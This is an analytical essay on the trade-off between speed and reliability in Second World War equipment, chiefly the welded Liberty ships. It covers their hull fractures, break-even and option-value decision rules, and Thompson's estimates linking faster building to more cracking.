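# Was it rational to accept unreliable equipment in wartime?

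## What was the choice between speed and reliability?

Early fielding means putting equipment into service before its makers have fixed its known or likely defects. During the Second World War, governments did this with ships, aircraft and weapons, usually because they judged that delay would do more harm than the faults. The main cases are the Liberty ship, a standard American cargo vessel; the B-29 bomber; the Mark 14 torpedo; the proximity fuze, which set off a shell as it passed close to its target; British air-defence radar; and the German Panther tank. Some of these were worth the risk, but not all.

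In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping told its inspectors, in a letter copied to the shipyards, that "early completion of serviceable ships" was "of greater national importance" than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability". The Bureau was a private organisation of shipowners, shipbuilders and operators. According to the Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a US Senate report, its main job was to classify merchant ships for insurance, which meant checking their design, materials and construction. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, takes the letter from Tyler's 1947 survey of ship fractures. Tyler adds that officials of the Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered the ships, discussed the letter at a meeting "without adverse comment".

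So the choice was made openly, and the Bureau endorsed it despite having the most reason of any body to insist on sound ships. It is less clear exactly what the Bureau gave up. Thompson reads the letter as an instruction to favour speed over safety, but the wording is narrower and concerns durability. A ship that wears out in ten years instead of twenty may be perfectly safe in its third year. The passage Thompson quotes also gives no figures, so an inspector could not have used it to work out how weak a weld to accept for a given number of days saved.

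### Reliability, defects and mature designs

Engineers give reliability an exact meaning. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, it is the probability that a system will work without failure for a particular time under specified conditions. If F(t) is the probability that a unit has failed by time t, then its reliability is

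R(t) = 1 − F(t).

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a car fuel pump. On the handbook's assumptions, about 30 per cent of the pumps fail within five years of typical use, so their reliability is about 0.70 for that period and that kind of use. A ship's reliability also depends on how long and in what conditions it is used. In peacetime a captain could ease a ship through a storm or run before it, but a Liberty ship in convoy had to hold its place and keep going, as the Truman Committee pointed out, and its hull took stresses far above the peacetime norm.

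Complicated machines are harder to make reliable. If a machine needs all its parts, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A machine with a hundred such parts, each 99 per cent reliable, works about 37 per cent of the time.

A defect is a fault that makes failure more likely. NIST distinguishes manufacturing mistakes that the final test misses, which are present from the first day, from defects that become apparent only in use. For wartime equipment, the source of the fault also matters. A careless weld weakens one ship, but a badly shaped hatch corner in the drawings weakens every ship built from them, and an inspector who compares ship with drawing will pass them all. This is a common flaw, meaning one shared by every unit of a type. Many units can fail for the same reason, perhaps in the same week, so it is unsafe to assume that failures will happen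 one at a time.

A design is mature once testing or use has exposed its main faults and its makers have removed them. Engineers run the equipment until something breaks, trace the cause, change the design and run it again. This improvement is called reliability growth. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American weapons programmes, describes mathematical models that tie the expected improvement directly to the total time spent on testing. Testing a design to maturity therefore delays the equipment's entry into service.

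Speed and reliability do not always conflict, though. The National Research Council found that commercial firms had generally achieved high reliability through careful initial design, while the US Department of Defense relied on long testing of complete systems to fix poor designs, mostly without success. Some reliability therefore takes almost no extra time if engineers attend to it early enough, and skipping that work to save time can cause delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 40 programmes that entered a Pentagon fast track between 2018 and 2025 and found that 18 of them started with immature technologies, which GAO counts among the reasons that usable equipment arrives late. This finding concerns individual technologies, but a design that combines several mature technologies can still be immature as a whole because nobody has yet run them together.

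### Why a war puts a price on time

In peacetime, a ship delivered a month late costs its owner roughly a month's earnings. In 1942 a late ship did much more harm, because men, munitions and supplies were of no use in Europe or the Pacific until ships carried them there. The Truman Committee called merchant tonnage the bottleneck of the whole war plan. The committee counted 1,375 ships in the American merchant fleet when the country entered the war, with a carrying capacity of nearly 12 million tons. By July 1942 the fleet had shrunk to just under 1,300 ships, because the enemy was sinking them faster than American yards could replace them.

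Delay meant that the army went without equipment it could have had. One Liberty ship could carry 440 tanks or 2,840 jeeps, by the committee's figures, and could cross the Atlantic in about two weeks, according to the American Bureau of Shipping's *The History*. A round trip therefore took about a month, not counting time in port. If a ship left the yard a month late, 440 tanks might not be in Britain when the army wanted them.

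American yards delivered 746 merchant vessels in 1942 and 1,896 in 1943. As ships became less scarce, a month's delay to any one of them mattered less, so putting speed ahead of durability, which made sense in early 1942, could have been wrong by 1944.

Defects also do harm, through losses, repairs, lost service and deaths that a slower programme would have avoided. In wartime much of this harm is lost time, as it is with delay. An editorial in the *New York Journal of Commerce* of 2 February 1943, which Thompson quotes, granted that nobody denied the need for speed, but argued that a ship was worth "practically nil" if its plates cracked or if it had to spend thirty to sixty days in a repair yard after a voyage or two. This was an overstatement, since sixty days is about a fifteenth of the two and a half years that ships from one large Californian yard served, on average, over the period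 Thompson studied. Only a ship that broke in two and sank was lost entirely. But the editorial was right that unreliable ships also cause delay, which the Bureau's wording obscures.

A claim of urgency needs evidence of what would be lost by waiting. The National Research Council blames "perceived urgency" for the fielding of unproven American weapons. Half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production. In 1942, the shipping figures provided a good part of the evidence that delay would do harm.

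### Three kinds of "rushed" equipment

People tend to call all of this equipment "rushed", which runs together three quite different decisions.

The Liberty ship was an old design built by a new method. Its hull came from a British tramp steamer whose basic plan, the Truman Committee thought, went back at least 25 years. The British had riveted that ship, but the American yards welded theirs because welding was faster. Welding had been used on large ships before. The Bureau had issued its first tentative rules for welded hulls in 1927, and ten years later it was certifying large tankers with all-welded cargo spaces. But no one had yet built this hull by welding, in the thousands, with a workforce largely new to the trade. Some of the ships cracked. The danger in this kind of haste is that people trust a product because its design is proven, even though the product is unproven in the respect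 that matters.

The United States government ordered production of the B-29, the heavy bomber it used against Japan, before testing was finished. This practice is now called concurrency. It saves time because the factory and the test programme run side by side, but when testing exposes a fault, the aircraft already built each need a retrofit, a repair or design change made to equipment already in service. Governments still buy weapons this way. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the US Air Force has chosen to start producing a new radar for its B-52 bombers with "very little development flight testing completed".

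The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines at the start of the war. The US Navy developed it in peacetime and tested it too little, largely to save money. Submarine crews went to war with an unreliable weapon and had not received it any sooner in exchange, so the Mark 14 was not a case of trading reliability for speed.

Where people rushed equipment to deliver it earlier, they can argue that the earlier delivery was worth the faults. Where they limited testing only to save money, they can defend the faults only by pointing to the savings, even if war broke out afterwards. Decisions within a single programme can also need separate judgements. Thompson found that some Liberty yards paid bonuses for fast work and that some welders faked their welds to earn them. The reasons for building welded ships do not justify that conduct.

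### What "rational" means

A choice is called rational here if it was the better one given what the decision-makers knew or could reasonably have found out. This definition does not judge them by hindsight, but it does hold them responsible for what they could easily have learned. An inquiry is reasonable when the time and money it requires are together less than the losses from the mistakes it would probably prevent. In a war, even an inexpensive test may therefore be unreasonable if it delays the ships by three months.

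Some problems in the Liberty ship programme were much easier to identify than others. The American Bureau of Shipping recounts that, once welded hulls had begun to crack, investigators took more than a year to reproduce the fracture in a laboratory. Nobody could have easily learned the physics in early 1942. Poor supervision of welders was easier to detect, and C. E. Wilson of the War Production Board found plenty of it when he toured the yards in early 1943.

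A rational choice can turn out badly, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was rational. Suppose a ministry has good grounds for believing that the chance of serious engine trouble is one in ten, and that a year without the aircraft would be worse than running that risk. If it orders the aircraft and the engines fail, it has been unlucky, and it would be right to decide the same way again on the same evidence. Now suppose the evidence had put the chance at nine in ten, high enough to make waiting the better course. If the ministry ordered the aircraft anyway, it decided badly, even if the engines held.

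A rational choice can still be unfair. It can benefit a country overall while putting the danger on people who had no say in it and got nothing for it. The Bureau's letter went to inspectors and shipyards, and the men who discussed it at the Maritime Commission were production officials. Neither group included the seamen who would be aboard if a hull gave way. The National Research Council sees a similar split in modern defence buying. A commercial manufacturer bears most of the risk of an unreliable product, through lost sales and warranty claims, but the government and military users bear most of the risk of unreliable weapons.

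The American Bureau of Shipping's own history repeats the description of the Liberty ships as the fleet that "helped win the war", and they very probably did help. The Truman Committee estimated that 1,419 of them had delivered some 30 million tons of cargo by the start of 1944, not counting shuttle work in the combat zones. This is evidence that the ships were worth having, which hardly anyone disputed. But the alternative to the Bureau's policy in 1942 was somewhat sounder ships, somewhat later, rather than no ships. Neither the cargo figures nor the Allied victory shows how that alternative would have turned out.

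Victory or defeat does not show whether a particular decision to accept unreliable equipment was right. The outcome of a war depends on many decisions, and a coalition with enough factories can win despite a good number of bad ones. The American submarine force was on the winning side with the unreliable Mark 14 torpedo, while Germany rushed the Panther tank into battle and lost. Judging the Bureau's letter would require knowing how many ships a stricter rule would have delayed, for how long, and how many fractures it would have prevented.

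## How can the cost of defects be weighed against the cost of delay?

A late ship and a broken ship both mean cargo that never arrives, so a planner can count the two harms in the same unit. Suppose a ministry can have a ship now or a sounder version of it later. Taking it now brings d extra months of service, each worth v loads of cargo, so the cost of delay is d·v. It also brings an added chance of failure, Δp. If each failure costs L loads, the expected cost of defects is Δp·L, and early fielding is the better choice when

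d·v > Δp·L.

Dividing by L gives the break-even failure rate, the added chance of failure at which fielding early and waiting are equally good:

break-even failure rate = d·v / L.

Suppose a ministry can put a cargo ship into service three months sooner by accepting an immature design. The ship carries one load a month, so early service gains three loads, but a failure loses the 30 more loads it would otherwise have carried. The ministry breaks even if early service raises the chance of failure by 3/30, or 10 percentage points. If the increase is 5 points, the expected loss is 1.5 loads and the ministry should take the ship early. If it is 15 points, the expected loss is 4.5 loads and the ministry should wait. The calculation uses only the increase in risk because a ship of mature design can also fail.

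Now suppose that the ship carries ammunition, and that a failure means an explosion that closes a busy port, with the loss of 1,000 loads. The break-even rate falls to 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The ship is as useful as before and fails no more often, but an added risk of 1 per cent, which was easily acceptable for the ordinary freighter, is now more than three times the break-even rate.

### Counting losses in a common unit

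Military analysts made this kind of comparison during the war. *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), by Morse and Kimball, who had both worked in the US Navy's Operations Research Group, describes a British Admiralty study that measured damage to cruisers in months of lost service. A damaged cruiser counted as the months it spent under repair, and a sunk one as 36 months, roughly the time it took to build another. A torpedo casualty meant about three times as much lost service as a bomb casualty, but a simple count of damaged ships would have made bombs look like the main danger because they caused more than half of the casualties.

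The same method covers failures short of total loss. If early fielding adds a 2 per cent chance of a sinking, which loses 30 loads, and a 20 per cent chance of a two-month repair, which loses two, the expected loss is 0.6 + 0.4, or one load. Each repair seems minor, but repairs make up two-fifths of the total.

The unit of comparison also has to fit the equipment's purpose. Some British merchant ships in the Mediterranean carried antiaircraft guns that shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed too few to justify the expense. After nearly a year of argument over whether the guns were worth it, analysts compared the damage to ships instead. They found that gunfire spoiled the attackers' aim and gave a ship a considerably better chance of escaping.

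Measuring the trade-off in cargo loads leaves out crew deaths. For benefits that officials cannot price, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, recommends working out how much the benefit would have to be worth to justify the proposal, then judging whether that value is likely. A ministry can treat deaths in a similar way. If each failure kills 20 men on average and early fielding adds 5 per cent to the risk of failure, it causes one expected death per ship and gains 1.5 loads, after subtracting the cargo lost through failures. Whoever takes the ship early must believe that 1.5 loads of cargo are worth a life. In wartime they may be, if soldiers would die without them.

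### What changes the break-even rate

A deadline can raise the break-even rate sharply. If the war will be over in six months, a ship that fails on its first voyage loses six loads rather than 30, while a three-month wait still loses three, so the break-even rate rises to 50 per cent. If waiting would take all six months, the sounder ship would arrive too late to carry anything, and an early ship with any chance of working would be better than none, provided its failure harms nothing else.

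Early delivery helps only if crews can use what arrives. Morse and Kimball recall many cases in which the forces had not learned to use a new weapon effectively before it became obsolete. They thought that teaching people to use weapons deserved as much effort as designing them, but they did not want to slow the introduction of new ones. In the decision rule, d should count only the months in which crews can use the equipment.

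Retrofits strengthen the case for early fielding because they prevent some later failures. Without a retrofit, the ministry ought to refuse the ship with an added risk of 15 per cent. If the yards can find and repair the fault soon enough to prevent two-thirds of those failures, the added risk falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 1.5 loads. Each ship loses another load because the repair keeps it in dock for a month. The total loss of 2.5 loads is less than the gain of three, so early fielding is now the better choice, though a seven-week repair would reverse the answer. Retrofits help less with shells and torpedoes, since engineers can fix only the unfired ones.

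A shared flaw makes failures happen together, even if their average number stays the same. Suppose each of a hundred ships has an added 5 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the fleet will lose about five, and the chance of losing more than ten is only about 1 per cent. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault that disables every ship, the expected loss is still five, but the fleet loses either no ships or all hundred. A supply system can absorb the loss of five ships. Losing all hundred might leave an army without food or fuel, and the harm per lost ship would then be far greater than the loss of its own 30 loads. If it were ten times as great, L would be 300 and the break-even rate would drop from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

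Common measures of uncertainty can hide this danger. Planners often quote a P90 figure, the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. For the shared fault, the P90 figure is zero ships lost, because there is a 95% chance that no ships are lost. HM Treasury warns that such figures often miss "tail risks", which are rare outcomes with extreme and disproportionate costs.

Failures that nobody notices are worse than their frequency suggests, because nobody begins a retrofit. Late in the Pacific war, American warships used radar to guide fighters towards Japanese suicide aircraft. Morse and Kimball report that the ships nearly always detected the raiders more than 75 miles away and directed fighters at them, yet too often the fighters failed to intercept. Experts who went aboard several ships found misaligned antennas, poorly trained operators and, in a number of cases, height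 readings that were wrong by more than 1,000 feet. If a device fails half the time without anyone noticing, the gain from having it early is halved. Commanders who have given up some other protection because they trust the device may be worse off than without it.

An enemy's response can also reduce the gain. In 1942 British aircraft with radar and searchlights began catching German submarines on the surface at night in the Bay of Biscay. The Germans fitted receivers that could detect the radar, and by late summer the area an aircraft effectively searched in an hour had fallen by about four-fifths. In early 1943 the British changed to a shorter wavelength that the receivers could not detect, and by midsummer the search rate had recovered. It fell again by autumn, as the Germans kept their submarines submerged and then fitted new receivers.

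If an enemy needs six months to counter a weapon whenever it first appears, fielding it early brings forward the six months before the counter arrives but doesn't lengthen them. Early fielding is then worthwhile only if the earlier months matter more, and a flawed first version may waste the surprise. A rival may respond by hurrying its own equipment into service. If that cancels two of the three months gained in the example, one load remains as the benefit and the break-even rate falls to 3.3 per cent. If it cancels all three, both sides have accepted the defects without any gain. But if the rival would have hurried anyway, its progress adds to the cost of delay.

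### The value of waiting for information

In the example, waiting three months produces a sounder ship. Waiting can also provide knowledge, which matters most when a decision is hard to undo. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50, and it will then stay there. At 10 per cent interest, the income from building now is worth $1,100, so the firm expects to make $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. It loses the first year's income but avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550. This plan is worth $386, which is $86 more than building now.

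That $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what the firm gains by waiting until it knows more before deciding. This value disappears if the firm can recover its money or cannot postpone the investment. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting outweighs the benefit of knowing the price. More generally, according to Pindyck, irreversibility affects the decision less when there is little time to wait or the cost of delay is high. Both conditions are common in war.

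Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the simplest version of their problem, an owner must choose whether to develop a tract of land now, which is permanent, or leave it alone and decide later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that their measure has the same form as the one in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Let B₀ be the later benefit of holding back and B₁ the later benefit of going ahead, both uncertain today. Then

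option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of learning the facts and then choosing the better course. The second is the result of choosing today, on averages alone. The first can never be smaller, and the two are equal when nothing the owner might learn would change the choice. Fisher accordingly stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

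Suppose a ship design has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault that would lose 30 loads per ship. A three-month trial would expose the fault, if it exists, with probability s, and engineers could then remove it. The trial would save 0.2 × s × 30, or 6s, loads per ship on average, but the delay would lose three. It is therefore worth holding only if s is above 50 per cent. A ministry that waits three months without testing, or runs a test too gentle to expose the fault, loses the same three loads per ship and gets no better ships.

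Irreversibility matters here because it makes L larger. If the yards could repair the damage and so reduce the loss from 30 loads to ten, even a perfect trial would save only two loads, which would not justify a three-month delay.

Delay can also do permanent harm. In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), acting at once becomes the better choice when waiting does enough irreversible damage. In war, a besieged city might surrender in the winter if its relief is delayed until better ships are ready in the spring.

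### Faults that appear only in use

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by waiting from learning by doing, which means developing it further or using it more widely and seeing what happens. Waiting postpones the benefits, while learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can then withdraw.

The US Navy learned only through use that its electric Mark 18 torpedo was less effective against merchant ships than its steam torpedoes. The Mark 18 left no wake, while steam torpedoes left a visible track that might warn the target and lead its escorts back to the submarine. The Mark 18 was much slower, at 29 knots against 46, but the Navy expected the lack of a wake to more than make up for this. After some months of use, analysts found that the success rate against merchant ships was 1.14 times as high for steam torpedoes,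 and that convoy escorts counterattacked no more often or more accurately when submarines used them. The analysts estimated that if every American submarine had carried only Mark 18s in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships than if they had carried only steam torpedoes. Morse and Kimball thought that no one could have predicted this before trying a wakeless torpedo in action. The Mark 18 did somewhat better against large warships, so the Navy still had a use for it.

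Only combat shows how equipment performs against a real enemy, but it is hard to trace a failure to its cause in combat because nobody can hold conditions steady and change one thing at a time. Morse and Kimball wanted controlled trials with ordinary crews as well, with someone analysing the results during the trial, before the crews and equipment dispersed.

A military can learn by doing while fielding only some of its equipment. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour having a regulator cap how fast a technology can spread and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, includes a limited trial as an alternative to both full deployment and waiting. In the shipping example, a ministry could send ten ships early and hold back ninety. It would gain 30 loads instead of 300, but a common flaw could then destroy only ten ships, and their crews might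 discover it in time to save the rest. A limited trial works badly for faults that take years to appear, and for a surprise weapon that the enemy will start to counter as soon as it sees one.

### When speed is no excuse

Early fielding can satisfy the rule and still be the wrong choice, because the rule compares only two options. Suppose the early ship has an added risk of 8 per cent. The expected loss is 2.4 loads against a gain of three, so taking the ship now is better than waiting three months. But if a three-day inspection would cut the added risk to 2 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by 1.8 loads and give up only a tenth of a load to delay. A ministry that skips the inspection gains almost no time, and urgency does not excuse the failures that follow. This is a false trade-off, because a cheap test or design change would have removed much of the risk with hardly any delay.

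Wartime forces neglected many improvements that required little time or effort. In one set of attacks by 17 squadrons in the Pacific, about one attack in 16 failed because the bombs stuck in the aircraft. The squadrons had not been checking the bomb shackles properly, and the failures fell markedly once they did. Specialists and fleet officers also devised a test for the height-finding radar. It took a ship about three hours and used one of its own aircraft as the target.

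Some British air squadrons set their anti-submarine depth charges to explode at 150 feet, although crews could not see a submarine that deep and so could not attack it. The usual setting then became 50 feet, as a compromise. After a year of argument, analysts went through the air force's own attack reports and found that in half the cases the submarine was on the surface or still partly visible when the charges fell. These were also the most accurate attacks, and for them 50 feet was too deep. The analysts calculated that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success, and within months of the change the attacks had become more than twice as effective. Developing a bigger explosive charge to get the same improvement would have taken years.

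Some precautions cost more than they save. Early in the Atlantic war, about 600 merchant ships received nets to stop torpedoes. In theory the nets gave 44 per cent protection, but they also slowed the ships. Submarines torpedoed 25 of these ships, only ten of which were known to have their nets in use. Analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice the value of those ships and cargoes, not counting maintenance. The analysts recommended fitting no more.

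### Deciding on the basis of guesses

The main objection to this kind of calculation is that nobody in a wartime ministry knows v, Δp or L, so a precise-looking answer may rest on three guesses. A break-even figure partly answers this objection because it requires no estimate of Δp. It is the added risk at which the decision would change, so officials have to judge only whether the true added risk is above or below it. HM Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a change in one assumption stops an option being value for money, and tells officials to calculate such values for at least the option they prefer.

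Rough numbers are often good enough. Morse and Kimball wanted their figures right only to within a factor of about three, because the improvements they were looking for were often threefold or tenfold. They advised treating two options as equal if their results differed by less than that. On this advice, a ministry with a break-even rate of 10 per cent can field equipment early if it estimates the added risk at 1 per cent, and should wait if it estimates the risk at 40 per cent. An estimate of 7 per cent is too close to the break-even rate to favour either choice.

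The break-even rate is an estimate, however. If d·v and L could each be wrong by a factor of three, a calculated 10 per cent might be anything from about 1 to 90 per cent. Someone also has to estimate a plausible range for the risk. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a critique of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes his suggestion of borrowing limits from comparable cases. For example, a regulator might use the official value of a human life, then $9 million, as an upper limit for harms short of death. A wartime ministry could use the record of older engines to set limits on the risk of a new one, but only to the extent that the new engine resembles them.

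The guesses also tend to be too optimistic. HM Treasury warns that people planning a project systematically underestimate its costs and duration and overestimate its benefits, and tells them to correct for the average error in past forecasts. For a hurried weapon, this would usually mean assuming a higher Δp, and also a smaller d if the early delivery date is more likely to slip than the later one.

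The method is weakest when a failure would be catastrophic. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 10 per cent, engineers need about 30 independent trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.3 per cent, as the ammunition ship would require, they need about 1,000. A ministry in a hurry will not run that many, so it has to rely on understanding why the equipment might fail, or find a way to limit the damage a failure would do.

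### Conditions that favour early fielding

Early fielding is more likely to be the right choice when:

- the equipment is scarce, and crews can use it as soon as it arrives;
- a later version would miss a deadline;
- a failure costs little beyond the unit that fails;
- no common flaw could disable a large part of the force at once;
- users would notice failures quickly, and engineers could correct them by retrofit;
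- further testing would be unlikely to expose the remaining faults;
- no cheap test or design change would remove them with little delay;
- the enemy could not soon cancel the advantage.

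## What went wrong with the Liberty ships, and what did it cost?

Some of the welded Liberty ships cracked, and a few broke in two. The surviving records are good enough to estimate how often this happened, what it cost and how much haste contributed. The published figures seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different ships and different kinds of damage.

### How a hull broke

A ship's hull works like a long hollow beam. When a wave lifts the middle, the bow and stern hang down and stretch the deck. Ordinary ship steel is ductile, so where it is overloaded it stretches slightly and passes some of the load to the surrounding metal. Some steel loses this ability in the cold, especially at a notch, such as a sharp corner, a small crack or a flaw in a weld. It then snaps, and the crack can cross the ship almost instantly.

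The Liberty ships used essentially the same steel that mills already made for riveted hulls. It met the specifications of the time, but these did not cover how it behaved at a notch in the cold. In March 1943 the tanker *Esso Manhattan* broke in two off New York. Its steel also met the standards, but impact tests showed that much of it was sensitive to notches and low temperature, according to a casualty report in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944). A test for this weakness therefore existed, but buyers did not ask for it. The US Ship Structure Committee explained in its letter introducing Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (1949) that buyers had not yet recognised notch sensitivity as important.

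Some of the notches were part of the Liberty ship's design. Its cargo hatches had square corners, which concentrated stress in the deck. In November 1943 the Liberty ship *John P. Gaines*, which had sailed from Dutch Harbor, Alaska, broke in two from cracks near the forward corners of a hatch amidships. Ten men died when their lifeboat disappeared. Two months later, cracks ran from the corners of two hatches on the *Samuel Dexter*. For three days the crew watched the cracks grow, and open and close by an inch as the ship moved. They abandoned the ship when the forecast worsened, and it drifted ashore in the Hebrides.

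Bad welds supplied other notches. The *Esso Manhattan* fracture began in a weld that contained slag and pores.

A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, because the next plate is a separate piece of metal. The Truman Committee compared such a hull to a patchwork quilt. Welding joins the plates into one continuous sheet, and a crack needs very little stress to keep running through it. Thompson recounts that the ore ship *Belle Isle* split across its deck in a calm sea in February 1943, but rivets in the side seams stopped the crack before it went all the way around the hull.

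The best-known fracture was in the *Schenectady*, a T2 tanker that Thompson and others wrongly call a Liberty ship. On the night of 16 January 1943 it lay in still water at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon, in air at about −3°C. Its cargo tanks were empty and it carried ballast and fuel towards the ends, so the hull was bending upwards in the middle. The Coast Guard calculated a deck stress of only 10,700 pounds per square inch, less than two-thirds of its figure for the *Samuel Dexter* on a standard wave. But there was a defective weld at a point where the design already concentrated stress, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI. The crack started there and ran through the deck and down both sides, with a noise that people heard a mile away, leaving only the bottom plating intact. The ship went into service after repairs.

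Ten other ships, eight of them standard Liberty ships, had already suffered class I fractures (cracks that sank a ship or put it in immediate danger), but the *Schenectady* was the first to break in full view of a city.

### Counting the fractures

The Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board of Investigation in April 1943, after the *Esso Manhattan* also broke. The Board produced an interim report in June 1944 and finished its work in July 1946 with its *Final report of a Board of investigation* (U.S. Navy Department, 1947). The final report's figures compare with the other main counts as follows.

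| Count | Ships covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board's interim report, in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings* | 2,993 large welded merchant ships of all types, to 1 April 1944 | 432 ships fractured, 95 of them in a potentially serious way; 6 lost |
| Truman Committee | 2,158 Liberty ships, to 1 May 1944 | 510 incidents, 103 of them in Group I |
| Board's final report | 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, to 1946 | 970 ships fractured; 8 lost; 26 deaths |
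| Thompson | Liberty ships only, to early 1946 | 103 ships with class I fractures; another 291 with class II |

A class II fracture did not endanger the ship immediately but could have grown into one that did. The committee's 103 and Thompson's 103 match by coincidence. The committee counted incidents, and one ship could have several, whereas Thompson counted ships. The Board's 970 ships, about a fifth of the fleet, include many with only minor cracks, which Thompson leaves out. His 394 Liberty ships are about 15 per cent of the standard ships built, and the 103 with class I fractures are about 4 per cent.

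Fractures led to the loss of eight welded ships, about one in 590. According to a lecture transcript, *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, four broke in two and crews abandoned the other four. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) gives a final count of 25 ships that suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom. Some popular accounts say fractures sank 200 Liberty ships, which would be 25 times too high even if all eight lost ships had been Liberty ships.

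The Board had a stake in its findings. It included the vice chairman of the Maritime Commission, which had ordered the ships, and the chief surveyor of the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classified them. It also relied on reports from ships and ports, which missed some cracks, according to *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), a summary of a chapter in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*. The number of minor fractures is therefore probably too low, though lost ships were much harder to overlook.

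Riveted ships failed too, so some of this damage would have happened without welding. Admiral Land, who headed the Maritime Commission, told the Truman Committee that more riveted ships than Liberty ships had failed completely. But his records were incomplete, and the committee did not give the number of riveted ships or the period the records covered. Without those figures, a failure rate cannot be calculated from his comparison.

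### Did faster building mean more fractures?

Thompson looked for a link between speed and fractures in the records of the California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, known as Calship. Of 306 standard Liberty ships from this yard, 63 had fractured by February 1946, 19 of them in class I. He tested whether ships that took less labour to build were more likely to fracture, allowing for the length of their war service and the date when the yard laid their keels. In symbols, his estimate is

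P = Φ(1.25 − 5.18H + 0.46S − 0.70D − 0.18T),

where

- P is the probability of at least one fracture;
- H is direct labour in millions of hours;
- S is war service in years;
- D is 1 for ships begun in or after May 1943, when design changes had become compulsory, and 0 for earlier ships;
- T is the time since the yard's first keel, in hundreds of days;
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, −1 gives 16 per cent and −2 gives about 2 per cent.

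Thompson predicted the probability of a fracture for ships begun before May 1943, assuming the average war service of 2.5 years. It rose from near zero to almost a third as direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours a ship to 350,000.

Most of that rise came with the last cuts in labour hours. For a ship begun in December 1942, his coefficients give a risk of about 1 per cent at 700,000 hours, 11 per cent at 500,000 and 33 per cent at 350,000. A yard could apparently save a great deal of labour before its ships became much less sound, though the exact shape of this curve depends partly on the formula he chose.

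Labour hours are a proxy for several changes that happened together. Calship needed fewer hours mainly because it had bought cranes and welding equipment. It also adopted automatic welding, which Thompson associates with weaker joints at critical points. His result therefore doesn't show that an extra 100,000 hours of work on the same ship, with the same equipment, would have prevented a given number of cracks.

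Calship was also an unusually bad yard. The Truman Committee's figures cover 1,655 Liberty ships from 16 yards. Counting minor cracks, 20.9 per cent of all the ships had cracked, but 43.4 per cent of Calship's had. Permanente No. 2, a yard in Richmond, California, used 352,000 labour hours on its last Liberty ship, against 475,000 at Calship, and only 7.9 per cent of its ships had cracked. The Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore used about as much labour as Calship, and 9.8 per cent of its ships had cracked, although Sinclair notes that it riveted part of its hulls.

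These gaps may partly reflect where the ships sailed, since the committee warned that ships suffered more damage in the North Atlantic or off Alaska. But Permanente No. 2 was building with less labour than Calship and had less than a fifth of its fracture rate. This suggests that Calship could have avoided many fractures without building much more slowly.

Thompson's figures come from his 1997 working paper. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2001 gives no fracture rates, but it still includes the main finding, that "part of" the yards' measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

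### The cost of a fracture

Thompson measured the losses from fractures in labour. He assumed that a class I fracture kept a ship out of action for two months of an average 2.5 years' service and needed 150,000 hours of repair work. For a class II fracture, he assumed one month and 50,000 hours. He valued lost service by the labour used to build the ship, so losing a tenth of a ship's service counted as losing a tenth of that labour.

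On these assumptions, the expected loss from fractures never exceeded 3 per cent of the initial labour requirement. That share is measured against the yard's first ship, which took more than four times as much labour as its quickest. For a ship built in 406,000 hours, Calship's record, with a one-in-three risk of fracture, the same assumptions give an expected loss of about 33,000 hours of labour, or 8 per cent of the labour used to build it, and about 13 days of service.

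Haste still saved labour overall, even after accounting for fractures. Cutting direct labour from 500,000 hours to 350,000 raised the risk of fracture by about 22 percentage points. An average fracture at Calship meant a loss of roughly 98,000 hours, so the added risk offset only about 21,000 of the 150,000 hours saved.

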